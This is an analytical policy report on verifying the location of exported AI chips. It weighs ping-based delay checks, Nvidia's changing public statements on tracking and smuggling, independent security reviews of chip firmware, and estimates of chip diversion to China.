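Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Outsiders can check part of this estimate because server rental prices are public. If servers rent for $100 a month each, 80 landmarks would cost $480,000 over five years, and 450 would cost $2.7 million. The estimate is plausible for a small network but too low for one as dense as the network in the American accuracy study, unless servers rent for less than the assumed $100. The cost of writing, testing and supporting the firmware is much harder to estimate without a chip designer's help.

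In their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared delay checks, which they call ping-based location verification, with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and geolocation. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the report in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

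To compare a ping-based system with physical inspections, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a few physical inspections.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows what such a comparison depends on. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips have been diverted, and that a ping system costs $1 million. An inspection costs $50,000, covers a site that should hold 1,000 chips and finds 50 missing, or one for every $1,000 spent. To match that, the ping system has to flag 1,000 chips, or 20 per cent of those diverted. If smugglers could copy keys cheaply and hide more than 80 per cent of their chips, inspections would find more missing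 chips per dollar. Any model of this kind has such a break-even point, and how well the keys are protected helps determine which method is more cost-effective.

CSET's ranking held across every combination of inputs it tried, so it does not depend on a particular price estimate. But all 10 million scenarios come from the same model, so any cheating method the model omits is missing from all of them. Feldgoise also said that ping-based checks have serious limitations, and that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

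### What a correct location leaves open

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, because useful results would require vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive verification. He also warns that tracking features would create security weaknesses, and that owners could disable the pings or route them through proxies, computers that pass on messages for others. Delay checks counter proxies well, because a proxy makes the reply later and can't answer by itself without the key. Disabling the pings makes the chip silent, which attracts attention. The proposals also don't need real-time tracking, because a check every few days would be enough.

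His other objections are harder to dismiss. A chip in Singapore has the same location whether it serves an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. By its own account, the interview-based proposal can't detect the use of permitted chips over the internet. Ping times help with only the first of the three tasks distinguished in IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*: verifying where a chip is, who has acquired or gained access to it, and what they use it for.

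Hoefer also expects false alarms to burden honest companies. How strong that objection is depends on how officials would use the results. Tim Fist, a former engineer who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. A list on which 29 per cent of the entries are diverted chips would greatly help an inspector, but it would be a poor basis for switching off chips automatically.

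### How independent were the sources?

IAPS, the interview-based proposal, Fist and CSET all either describe delay checks as workable or favour them over other forms of electronic tracking. Fist and the interview-based proposal agree that these checks could identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. CNAS (2025) also recommends that chip designers add location checks in software, so that owners can prove their chips are not in China.

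Several of these opinions come from the same small group of people. The interview-based proposal builds on Brass and Aarne's paper. Aarne and Fist had co-written *Secure, Governable Chips*, the CNAS report on operating licences. The proposal cites that report and a later CNAS paper that Fist also co-wrote. Fist, whom Reuters quoted in support of the idea, had helped to develop proposals of this kind.

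CSET's researchers work at a different institution and ran their own simulation, so their ranking of the methods is a more independent check. But they divide geolocation into methods based on GPS, network topology and pings, much as Brass and Aarne did in 2024 and others did earlier. This shared classification makes it more likely that both teams would overlook a method that fits none of the three groups, though it does not make the conclusion wrong.

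The overlap matters most for claims that readers can't check, such as how much work the feature would be for Nvidia or how hard it would be to copy a key. It doesn't matter for the distance formula, because anyone can repeat the calculation. The accuracy figures also have independent support, since network researchers measured them for purposes unrelated to chip exports.

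## How much is a manufacturer's own statement worth?

Nvidia is best placed to say how quickly its chips can sign a ping and how hard their keys would be to copy. It hasn't published either fact, but since 2025 it has often made general statements about tracking to reporters, to Congress and on its blog. Readers can check some of these statements against later events and so judge how far a feasibility study can rely on a manufacturer's word.

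### The record from May 2025 to December 2026

In May 2025, as members of Congress prepared the Chip Security Act, Reuters reported that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. Reuters paraphrased the claim, and Nvidia declined to comment for the article. The same month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that he considered diversion implausible because the parts travel inside servers the height of a wardrobe and the weight of an elephant.

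That summer the Chinese government summoned Nvidia over American proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips. About a week later, in early August, the company published a reply in English and Chinese, the Taipei Times reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities* identifies the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer. Reber wrote that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security, and a kill switch lets someone else disable the device remotely. He did not count optional software under the user's control, such as a phone's "find my phone" function, as a hardware backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*.

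In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators later read the remark back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that on 10 December Nvidia confirmed it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which is called Fleet Intelligence. In a written statement quoted by TRT World, Nvidia presented it as a way for data centre operators to monitor the "health and inventory" of their chips.

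Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body of American chip companies that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 3 March, its president John Neuffer rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms".

MIT Technology Review approached Nvidia on the subject in early October 2026. According to Infobae, the company avoided the question and sent a statement that described the diversion authorities and the press had found as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

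On 12 November the same magazine published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, the physicist who in 2025 had called the technology readily available. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" and saying that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

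On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud operators that specialise in AI to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips an operator has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. By Nvidia's own count, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips. Udinmwen points out that the company had not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what penalties it would impose.

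Three days later Huang testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. *'I need to be more careful'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the supply chain "complicated and vast" and spoke of "sources of leakages" between the company and its customers.

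### Which statements contradict one another?

The claim that Nvidia could not track its chips could mean that it had no working tool, that it had no right to demand the data from owners, or that nobody could build such a tool. The software of December 2025 disproves only the last of these, since Nvidia could have lacked a tool in May and had one by December. As for the right to demand data, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for some operators in November 2026, so it could presumably have proposed such a condition earlier. Reuters paraphrased the claim, so readers can't tell which meaning Nvidia intended, and a study that cited it as proof of technical impossibility would have gone beyond the evidence.

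Nvidia's statements about diversion are harder to reconcile. Within 19 months, the company went from claiming "no evidence" to claiming "no diversion", then an "insignificant" amount, and finally to Huang's admission under oath. American prosecutors were already charging Nvidia customers with smuggling in 2025, which makes it less likely that diversion began only after the first denials.

When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether chips were being diverted at the time of the Bloomberg interview, Huang answered about only one customer, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. He said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips. That may be true even though the broader denial was wrong. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had already put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, five months before the interview. The Korea Times' *Jensen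 Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's explanation that Nvidia's inspectors got the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look in all the boxes.

Huang testified that he heard about the no-sale list only later and couldn't recall when. If that is true, he may have spoken sincerely in November 2025 while colleagues held information that should have changed his answer. A chief executive's statement may leave out what others at the company know. Lawmakers also reported that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it. A researcher who hears that a company "has found nothing" should therefore ask who at the company was responsible for checking and whether they did.

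The statement about backdoors doesn't conflict with the location software. Reber made an exception for optional software under the user's control, and the December 2025 version fitted that description. The new requirement makes the software compulsory for some operators, so it is harder to call optional. But software that the operator knows about and installs is still not a hidden backdoor, and the announcement describes nothing that would let Nvidia switch chips off.

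The association's "potentially infeasible" and Nvidia's reported "of course we can do this" can both be accurate. The association speaks for many companies, and a smaller chip designer might struggle with a rule that Nvidia could meet. It also objected to "on-chip mechanisms", but according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft bill would let a company comply through facility inspections, company declarations or pings. Nvidia's representatives may have had the easier options in mind, although Bot Mutiny places their remark in a discussion of technical safeguards.

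Feasibility also depends on the deadline. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the bill would take effect 180 days after enactment. It also reports that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, and that IAPS thought a software version might take as little as six months. A new hardware mechanism would therefore miss the deadline, while a software one might just meet it. A speaker who says only "feasible" or "infeasible" could mean either mechanism.

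The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also claims that Nvidia has made a public admission. In *The Chip Security Act*, the fund quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". MIT Technology Review, however, judged that Foster's account went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. The two are compatible if Nvidia meant only that engineers could write such software, not that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Readers would need the text surrounding the quotation to tell which Nvidia meant.

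### Locating a cooperating customer's chip

Customers must install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch's report that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory".

Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips, sends 200 to China and runs the tool on the other 800. The tool correctly reports 800 chips in Malaysia. Nobody learns about the missing 200 until someone compares the report with a record of what the operator bought. Nvidia may not have a complete record, because its chips pass through server makers and other firms. Huang told the senators that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". An auditor from the Commerce Department could demand purchase records and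 the tool's output from the operator, then count the chips on site.

The tool's resistance to cheating also depends on who measures the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. If the servers measure it and sign the result, the owner can make a chip look further away but not closer. If the owner's software measures it, a dishonest owner could alter the clock or the result. The tool could work perfectly for an honest owner in both cases, so its use on 100,000 chips doesn't show that it resists cheating.

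In his opening statement to the Senate, Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a technology for detecting and preventing chip smuggling, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone. Two months earlier, Nvidia had avoided the magazine's question. The requirement for foreign operators makes his description more plausible than it was in October, because auditors now have a reason to visit an operator that refuses to run the tool or reports too few chips. But his description still overstates what the tool can do, since detecting and preventing smuggling also requires an audit.

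The published facts support only the finding that Nvidia can help a willing customer show where its chips are. A study would misuse Nvidia's statements if it cited the software as proof that Nvidia can catch smugglers, or cited the software's inability to find smuggled chips as proof that location checks don't work.

### The industry's reasons

Readers can assess many of the chip industry's reasons for its opposition without trusting the people who gave them. A company's interest matters much more when it asserts something only it can see than when it makes an argument anyone can follow.

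Several of the reasons are technical. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill. They pointed out that nobody had tested location checks across a worldwide fleet, against attackers or for reliability, and that demonstrations in controlled conditions are weak evidence of how the checks would work on tens of millions of chips. Many data centres are "air-gapped" (not connected to the internet), so they can't answer a ping. Smugglers would also look for ways around the checks, and Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

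Most of these points are correct but limited. The published experiments on location checks didn't include a determined smuggler who controlled the chip. The Action Fund replies that air-gapped sites could use on-site audits or certificates instead, which answers the air-gap objection to the bill but not to pings. It also complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence. This is a fair reply to the demand for validation on a global scale, but it doesn't answer the demand for tests against attackers, which a laboratory could run on a few chips before any law took effect.

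Reber argued that a kill switch is a permanent weakness that hackers could find, like a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps after the sale. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, which the government abandoned after protests. His argument has force against the operating licences that CNAS and Petrie proposed, because a chip that stops without a licence gives someone else a way to stop it. It has little force against the Chip Security Act. The Action Fund quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require kill switches or anything else that hinders a chip's function, and a delay check needs no access to the customer's data. Reber's argument would apply to the stricter bill that Foster has announced for 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

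The industry worries that foreign buyers will stop trusting American chips. Neuffer warned that hasty rules would undermine this trust and hurt American exports and leadership. China's summons to Nvidia shows that the concern has some basis, because a government can distrust a feature even if engineers consider it harmless. Transformer describes a loss of trust as a possible opening for Chinese competitors such as Huawei, though Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

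When the industry calls a mechanism "costly", rough figures for Nvidia indicate that the running costs of a server network can't be the main concern. IAPS estimated that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. In Nvidia's financial year to January 2025, sales in China were $17 billion, or 13 per cent of the total, which puts total sales at about $131 billion. The largest server network would have cost about 0.01 per cent of that. Losing 1 per cent of sales because buyers were nervous would have cost $1.3 billion, over 100 times as much.

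The associations also wanted Congress to first fund the agencies that enforce export controls, and asked for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, to review the feasibility of location checks before any law required them. The review would delay the bill, which suits companies that oppose it, but it would also produce the independent tests that feasibility studies lack.

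### What makes a statement credible

Five criteria help in weighing a company's statement: what the speaker gains if people believe it, how specific it is, whether it is written or spoken, what the speaker risks if it is false, and whether anyone can check it later.

| Statement | Speaker's interest | Specific? | Form | Risk if false | Can anyone check it later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cannot track chips after sale (2025) | Avoids a duty to track | No, it has several meanings | Public claim, known here in paraphrase | Low | Partly, from later products |
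| "No evidence" of diversion (May 2025) | Avoids tighter controls | No, it depends on how hard anyone looked | Oral, to reporters | Some, to reputation and with investors | Yes, through prosecutions |
| No backdoors (August 2025) | Keeps foreign customers | Fairly | Written, by a named executive | High if someone finds one | Only if it is false |
| Software can indicate a chip's country (December 2025) | Mixed, since it promotes a product but invites regulation | Yes | Confirmed to the press | High, because customers would notice | Yes, by running it |
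| "Potentially infeasible" (March 2026) | Helps to stop the bill | No | Written | Almost none | Hardly |
| "Of course we can do this" (November 2026) | Against Nvidia's apparent interest, for Foster's | No | Oral and second-hand | Almost none for Nvidia | Only if Nvidia builds it |
| Chips are being smuggled (December 2026) | Against Nvidia's interest | Partly, without numbers | Oral, under oath | Possible prosecution | Yes, through prosecutions |

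The confirmation of the location software is the strongest statement about feasibility in the table, mainly because customers can run the software and see whether it works. The weakest is Neuffer's "potentially infeasible." He put it in writing, but because he said "potentially," he could still defend the statement if someone built a working mechanism next year.

Putting a statement in writing helps because it preserves the exact words. The Senate testimony was oral, but there is a video of it. Hendrix (2026) warns in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* that software produced the transcript, and refers readers to the video for exact wording. Foster's conversations with Nvidia left no public record, so readers cannot check whether "this" meant pings, inspections or something else.

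Witnesses who can be punished for lying have a reason to say little. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that after Huang's closed session with House members, Representative Brian Mast complained that the phrases he heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". A company engineer questioned under oath about secure boot would probably answer the same way whenever they were unsure of their memory. Sworn testimony is therefore good evidence for what a witness affirms, but a witness's failure to mention something is poor evidence that it didn't happen.

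A manufacturer's interests also change over time. Nvidia had reason to understate its chips' location capabilities in 2025, but had some reason to overstate them by November 2026. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero by August 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress was threatening stricter laws, and the newspaper noted that Nvidia's tracking requirement might address some of lawmakers' concerns.

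### From a statement to a probability

A likelihood ratio shows how far a statement should change a reader's mind. It compares how probable the statement is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if claim is true) / P(statement if claim is false).

Suppose a reader gives even odds that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements, and the trade association then calls them infeasible. If they are infeasible, the association would almost certainly say so, perhaps 95 per cent of the time. But if they are feasible, an association whose members dislike the bill might still call them infeasible 70 per cent of the time. The statement is therefore 0.95 / 0.70, or 1.36, times as likely if the requirements are infeasible, which raises the probability that they are from 50 to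 58 per cent. The increase is small because the association would probably make the statement either way. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured how often trade associations make such claims wrongly.

An admission can move belief much further. A statement against interest harms its speaker if people believe it, so the speaker is less likely to make it when it is false. Suppose Nvidia's representatives would privately admit feasibility 30 per cent of the time if the company could comply, and only 2 per cent of the time if it could not. An admission would then be 15 times as likely if compliance were feasible, and hearing one would raise the probability of feasibility from 50 to 94 per cent. Even an admission that is unlikely when true is strong evidence if it is much less likely when false.

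This calculation does not account for the fact that the reader has the admission secondhand, from Foster, a cosponsor of the bill who benefits if colleagues believe that Nvidia can comply. He might have remembered a polite general remark as a firm promise, or taken an answer about one option to cover the whole bill. His experience in designing chips makes a technical misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't remove his interest in the bill.

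Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a report like this would have appeared regardless of what Nvidia said. In the remaining 80 per cent of cases, it appears only if Nvidia made the admission. The probability of the report is then

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44 if compliance is feasible, and

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.216 if it is not.

The ratio drops from 15 to about 2, and the probability of feasibility from 94 to 67 per cent. Even a small chance of an unreliable report does a lot of damage:

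| Chance that the report would appear regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability of feasibility, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 | 94% |
| 5% | 4.9 | 83% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 56% |

The admission was strong evidence because there was only a 2 per cent chance of hearing it if it were false. A 5 per cent chance that the report is unreliable is already larger than that. If that chance is 50 per cent, Foster's report is about as uninformative as the trade association's objection.

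The 2 per cent may also be too low. A private remark to one lawmaker is less risky for a company than a public one, particularly if it leaves no record. Representatives might gain from appearing cooperative while they try to influence the bill. Engineers also like to say that they can build things. If Nvidia's representatives would say "of course we can" 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the ratio would be 3 even with a perfectly reliable witness, and the probability of feasibility would be 75 per cent.

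Nvidia's failure to deny Foster's account is very weak evidence that the account is true, because Nvidia often leaves such questions unanswered. It had also declined to comment to Reuters and had not replied to Transformer. The coverage in Bot Mutiny, Newsroom America and Infobae adds no evidence, since all three report the same interview.

The trade association's objection and Congressman Foster's report contradict each other, but a reader can combine them as separate pieces of evidence. For a reader who starts at 50 per cent, the objection reduces the odds of feasibility from 1 to 0.70 / 0.95, or 0.74. Multiplying by Foster's ratio of 2.04 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60 per cent, which is only slightly above the starting point. This assumes that, given the truth about feasibility, neither statement made the other more likely.

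The method also explains why "no evidence of diversion" deserved so little weight. An honest company will always say this when no chips are being diverted, but it will also say it when its search misses diversion that is happening. If the search would detect diversion 90 per cent of the time, finding nothing raises the probability of no diversion from 50 to 91 per cent. If it would detect diversion only 20 per cent of the time, finding nothing raises that probability from 50 to 56 per cent.

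Outside evidence suggests that Nvidia's search was closer to the weak one. The Business Times article, a *New York Times* investigation, counted about three dozen trade compliance staff among Nvidia's 42,000 employees. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the technology analyst Gregory Allen describes a 2025 conversation with Nvidia's export control executives. He said they assured him that they took compliance seriously but acknowledged that they had not read news reports on how smugglers could get around their safeguards. Allen is a critic of the company, and his account, like Foster's, is second-hand and oral. But it is more specific than Foster's, and the executives could confirm or deny it under oath.

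Nvidia's admission in December 2026 went against its interest, since it strengthened the case for stricter controls. But by then a denial would also have been risky. Prosecutors had brought charges, senators had the earlier statements in front of them, and a false answer under oath could have led to prosecution. Almost any chief executive would have conceded that some smuggling occurred. The concession is reliable, but readers who had followed the prosecutions learned little from it. The chief executive's explanation, that the supply chain is too complicated to track, serves the company's interest, and readers should weigh it as they would any other claim that shifts responsibility.

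The probabilities for Foster's account also apply only to the claim that Nvidia could comply with the bill. The draft accepted inspections and declarations, so even certainty that Nvidia could comply would not establish that a ping-based check could withstand a smuggler. Researchers who want to know whether it could should ask Nvidia a narrower question, such as what is the shortest time an H100 needs to sign a fresh random number at any clock speed its owner can set. If Nvidia replied in writing that the minimum was six milliseconds, anyone with an H100 could test the answer, and a single faster signature would disprove it.

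## How can industry-held facts be checked without taking a company's word?

Anyone with an H100 can measure how long it takes to produce a signature, but most of what chip companies know is harder to find out. Researchers can test the product themselves, persuade the manufacturer to allow an inspection, rely on a government's power to demand answers, or use indirect evidence such as court cases and trade records.

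### Testing a chip from outside

Gu and colleagues studied the H100 by watching the software around it. They added their own logging to drivers whose source code Nvidia has published, and loaded modified libraries to record what the closed software was doing. They compared these records with Nvidia's patents to work out which processor on the chip does what.

An interview with an outside specialist could not have produced these results. Commands to the chip pass through memory that the machine's operator can read. The researchers found that Nvidia encrypts the commands but leaves most of the accompanying data readable, such as each command's place in the queue. An operator could follow the chip's activity and perhaps reorder or repeat commands. Large data transfers also took longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. Most bulk data was protected. The researchers reported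 their findings to Nvidia before publishing them.

With confidential computing on, 99.78 per cent of the roughly 4.2 million addresses the researchers read returned zero. A zero can mean that the chip is hiding a register or that no register exists there, so the scan can't show how much the protection covers. Their server held eight H100s, but its confidential mode worked with only one at a time, so they could discuss the multi-chip mode but not test it. Their findings may also soon be out of date, because the driver code suggests that Blackwell chips can start up differently.

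The study assumed an attacker who controls the host machine but does not open the chip's packaging to probe the circuits. That assumption suits a hospital worried about data-centre staff. With an operating licence or a location check, the likely attacker is the chip's owner, who can work on it for months. Gu and colleagues point out that physical probing is difficult and often destroys the chip, but a smuggler with thousands of chips can accept losing some.

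Few outsiders test the security of AI chips. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential computing, while the recent research they list on Nvidia's version is mostly about making it faster. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also takes the chips' confidentiality and integrity protections as given and measures how much these protections slow the chips down. The security company CENSUS tested attestation on Google machines with Intel processors and Nvidia H100s. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, its tools included Intel's and Nvidia's verification services, so part of the test still relied on the manufacturers.

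An outside test could help determine whether the H100 has rollback protection, a question Petrie had to answer from a product brief. A team would try to install an older, signed firmware version through the normal update procedure. If the chip ran that version, it would have no effective rollback protection against it. A failed attempt would show only that the normal procedure blocks that version.

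### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Thousands of customers had a reason to defeat the limiter. Nvidia said that it relied on a secure "handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which was supposed to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

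Within three weeks, Nvidia itself released a test version of the driver that lifted the limit on some cards. Nvidia said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but users had already copied it. Nvidia revised the limiter for later cards, but by August 2021 mining software had recovered about 70 per cent of their full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

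Nvidia may have described the handshake correctly and still been wrong about what it would achieve. The first failure involved a driver from Nvidia itself, so nobody had to break the cryptography. A firmware licence would have the same weakness if Nvidia signed firmware without the licence check and chips continued to accept it.

About 15 months also passed between the first limited card and the NiceHash program, which is only a rough guide to timing for an AI chip. Nvidia would probably protect a licence required by law more carefully than a sales measure for gamers. But a smuggler would have a stronger incentive than the miners, who were trying to double the output of a card costing a few hundred dollars, because the smuggler would be trying to restore chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

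### Opening the design by agreement

Gu and colleagues had to infer the behaviour of firmware that Nvidia's engineers can read. In 2022 Intel let a team from Google read some of its unreleased code for Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the protection in Intel's main processors that can work alongside Nvidia's confidential computing. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes nine months of work on design documents and source code. Google's engineers put questions to Intel's in regular meetings and through a shared list of issues.

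The team considered 81 possible lines of attack and confirmed ten security flaws. The worst would have let untrusted code run in one of the processor's most privileged modes, and Intel rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Intel corrected nine of the flaws in its code and dealt with the tenth by changing its guidance for the firmware that starts the machine. Most of the flaws were logical errors in long sequences of steps, and an outsider with only a finished processor would probably have struggled to find them.

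Aktas and colleagues reviewed Intel's TDX without a test machine, the hardware design or access to microcode, the lowest level of instructions in the processor. Intel also withheld the source code of MCHECK, which checks the machine's settings before TDX starts. A flaw in MCHECK could compromise everything that starts afterwards. The reviewers acknowledge that some aspects of their review "are based on trust".

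Google published the report under its own name in April 2023, and Intel fixed the flaws before releasing the product. According to Google Project Zero (2023), Google's security research group, Intel also published the reviewed source code so that other researchers could continue the work. But the report omits some flaws for brevity. None of the flaws received a public identifier, the number security staff use to look up a vulnerability, because the code was unreleased.

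Google was also a customer that wanted to offer TDX to its own cloud users, so it had a strong reason to look for flaws before relying on the product, but less reason to publish a conclusion that would frighten those users. Readers can more easily judge a review done by agreement with the manufacturer if it states whether the manufacturer could edit the report or stop its publication.

The two companies repeated the exercise in 2025, this time with a machine on which Google could test attacks. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, report one flaw that let a machine's operator take over a protected customer's system completely, and four that could leak confidential memory from the TDX software. Unlike in 2022, customers were already using the affected version. In Intel's account of the review, *Safeguarding Foundational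 Technologies*, Valamehr (2026) adds that Intel patched all five vulnerabilities and that Google flagged another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. MCHECK's source code was still unavailable.

Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed the same version of TDX together and found several other vulnerabilities. Even a thorough review can't show that no flaws are left. Google's first team found ten flaws. If that was 80 per cent of the total, two or three remained; if it was 40 per cent, 15 remained. Nobody knows the true percentage, and it can't be worked out from the later reviews because Intel had added almost 35,000 lines of code in the meantime.

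No AI chip maker appears to have published a review as deep as Google's, though AMD has come closest. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a programme in which outside security firms review a device's firmware and publish a short report. AMD was among the first to try this with its MI300X AI chip. The Open Compute Project, the industry group that runs the programme, named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as participating manufacturers at the start, but not Nvidia.

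The published reports contain much less than Google's. IOActive (2026), one of the approved security firms, says in a brochure that the full report stays confidential and only the short form becomes public. The manufacturers are also IOActive's clients, and it offers to help them get certified, so it has a commercial reason to keep them satisfied.

Nvidia has accepted narrower outside testing. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 passed validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Corsec worked for Nvidia on the process. The validation shows that the module meets published requirements, whereas Google's team was looking for flaws that nobody had listed.

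More firmware audits may exist than the public can see. According to Bryankel, many data centre operators already hire specialists to audit manufacturers' firmware, and the results usually stay with the operator who paid. Researchers could therefore ask cloud operators in interviews whether they have had Nvidia's firmware audited, even if the operators can't share the findings.

### Requiring an answer

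Manufacturers agree to reviews when they want them or when an important customer insists. A government can ask many companies at once, as the US Commerce Department did in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*.

The request was voluntary. The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer, and published results about four months after the request. But Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that "in a few instances" the department "didn't really get what we needed" (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). She planned to approach those companies one by one.

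The public saw summary figures. Median demand among buyers was up to 17 per cent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* reports that the median stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. Medians like these describe an industry well but don't show how individual companies differ. If five buyers hold enough chips for 1, 3, 4, 30 and 60 days, the median is four days, and a reader can't tell that two of them have no shortage.

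The Defense Production Act would have allowed the government to go further. Section 705 lets it subpoena documents and testimony and require companies to provide information about the industrial base. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large chip company, but the prison term might concern the executive responsible. If a company asks for confidential treatment, the government cannot publish its answers unless it finds that withholding them would harm national defence.

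Compulsory surveys therefore help officials more than outside researchers, and the difference is larger for AI chips. With 150 respondents, the department can publish a median without exposing anyone. But Nvidia dominates AI chip design, so if the department asked designers how much free secure memory their products have, a useful summary would practically reveal Nvidia's answer, and officials would probably have to withhold it. There are more cloud operators, so a survey of their repair rates or network routes could produce publishable figures.

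Court cases make facts about named companies public, but only the facts that prosecutors choose to include. The indictment of several employees of the server maker Supermicro alleges that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that was passing them on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China. Epoch AI also notes a long gap between the government's hold on shipments to the front company and the public charges. During that gap, officials knew about a major case that researchers could not include in any estimate.

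Sworn testimony, such as that of Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026, is fully public when the hearing is open. But witnesses only have to answer the questions lawmakers ask, and lawmakers have rarely asked about signing times or secure memory.

### Estimating smuggling from its traces

Nobody has a complete record of how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Epoch AI estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.

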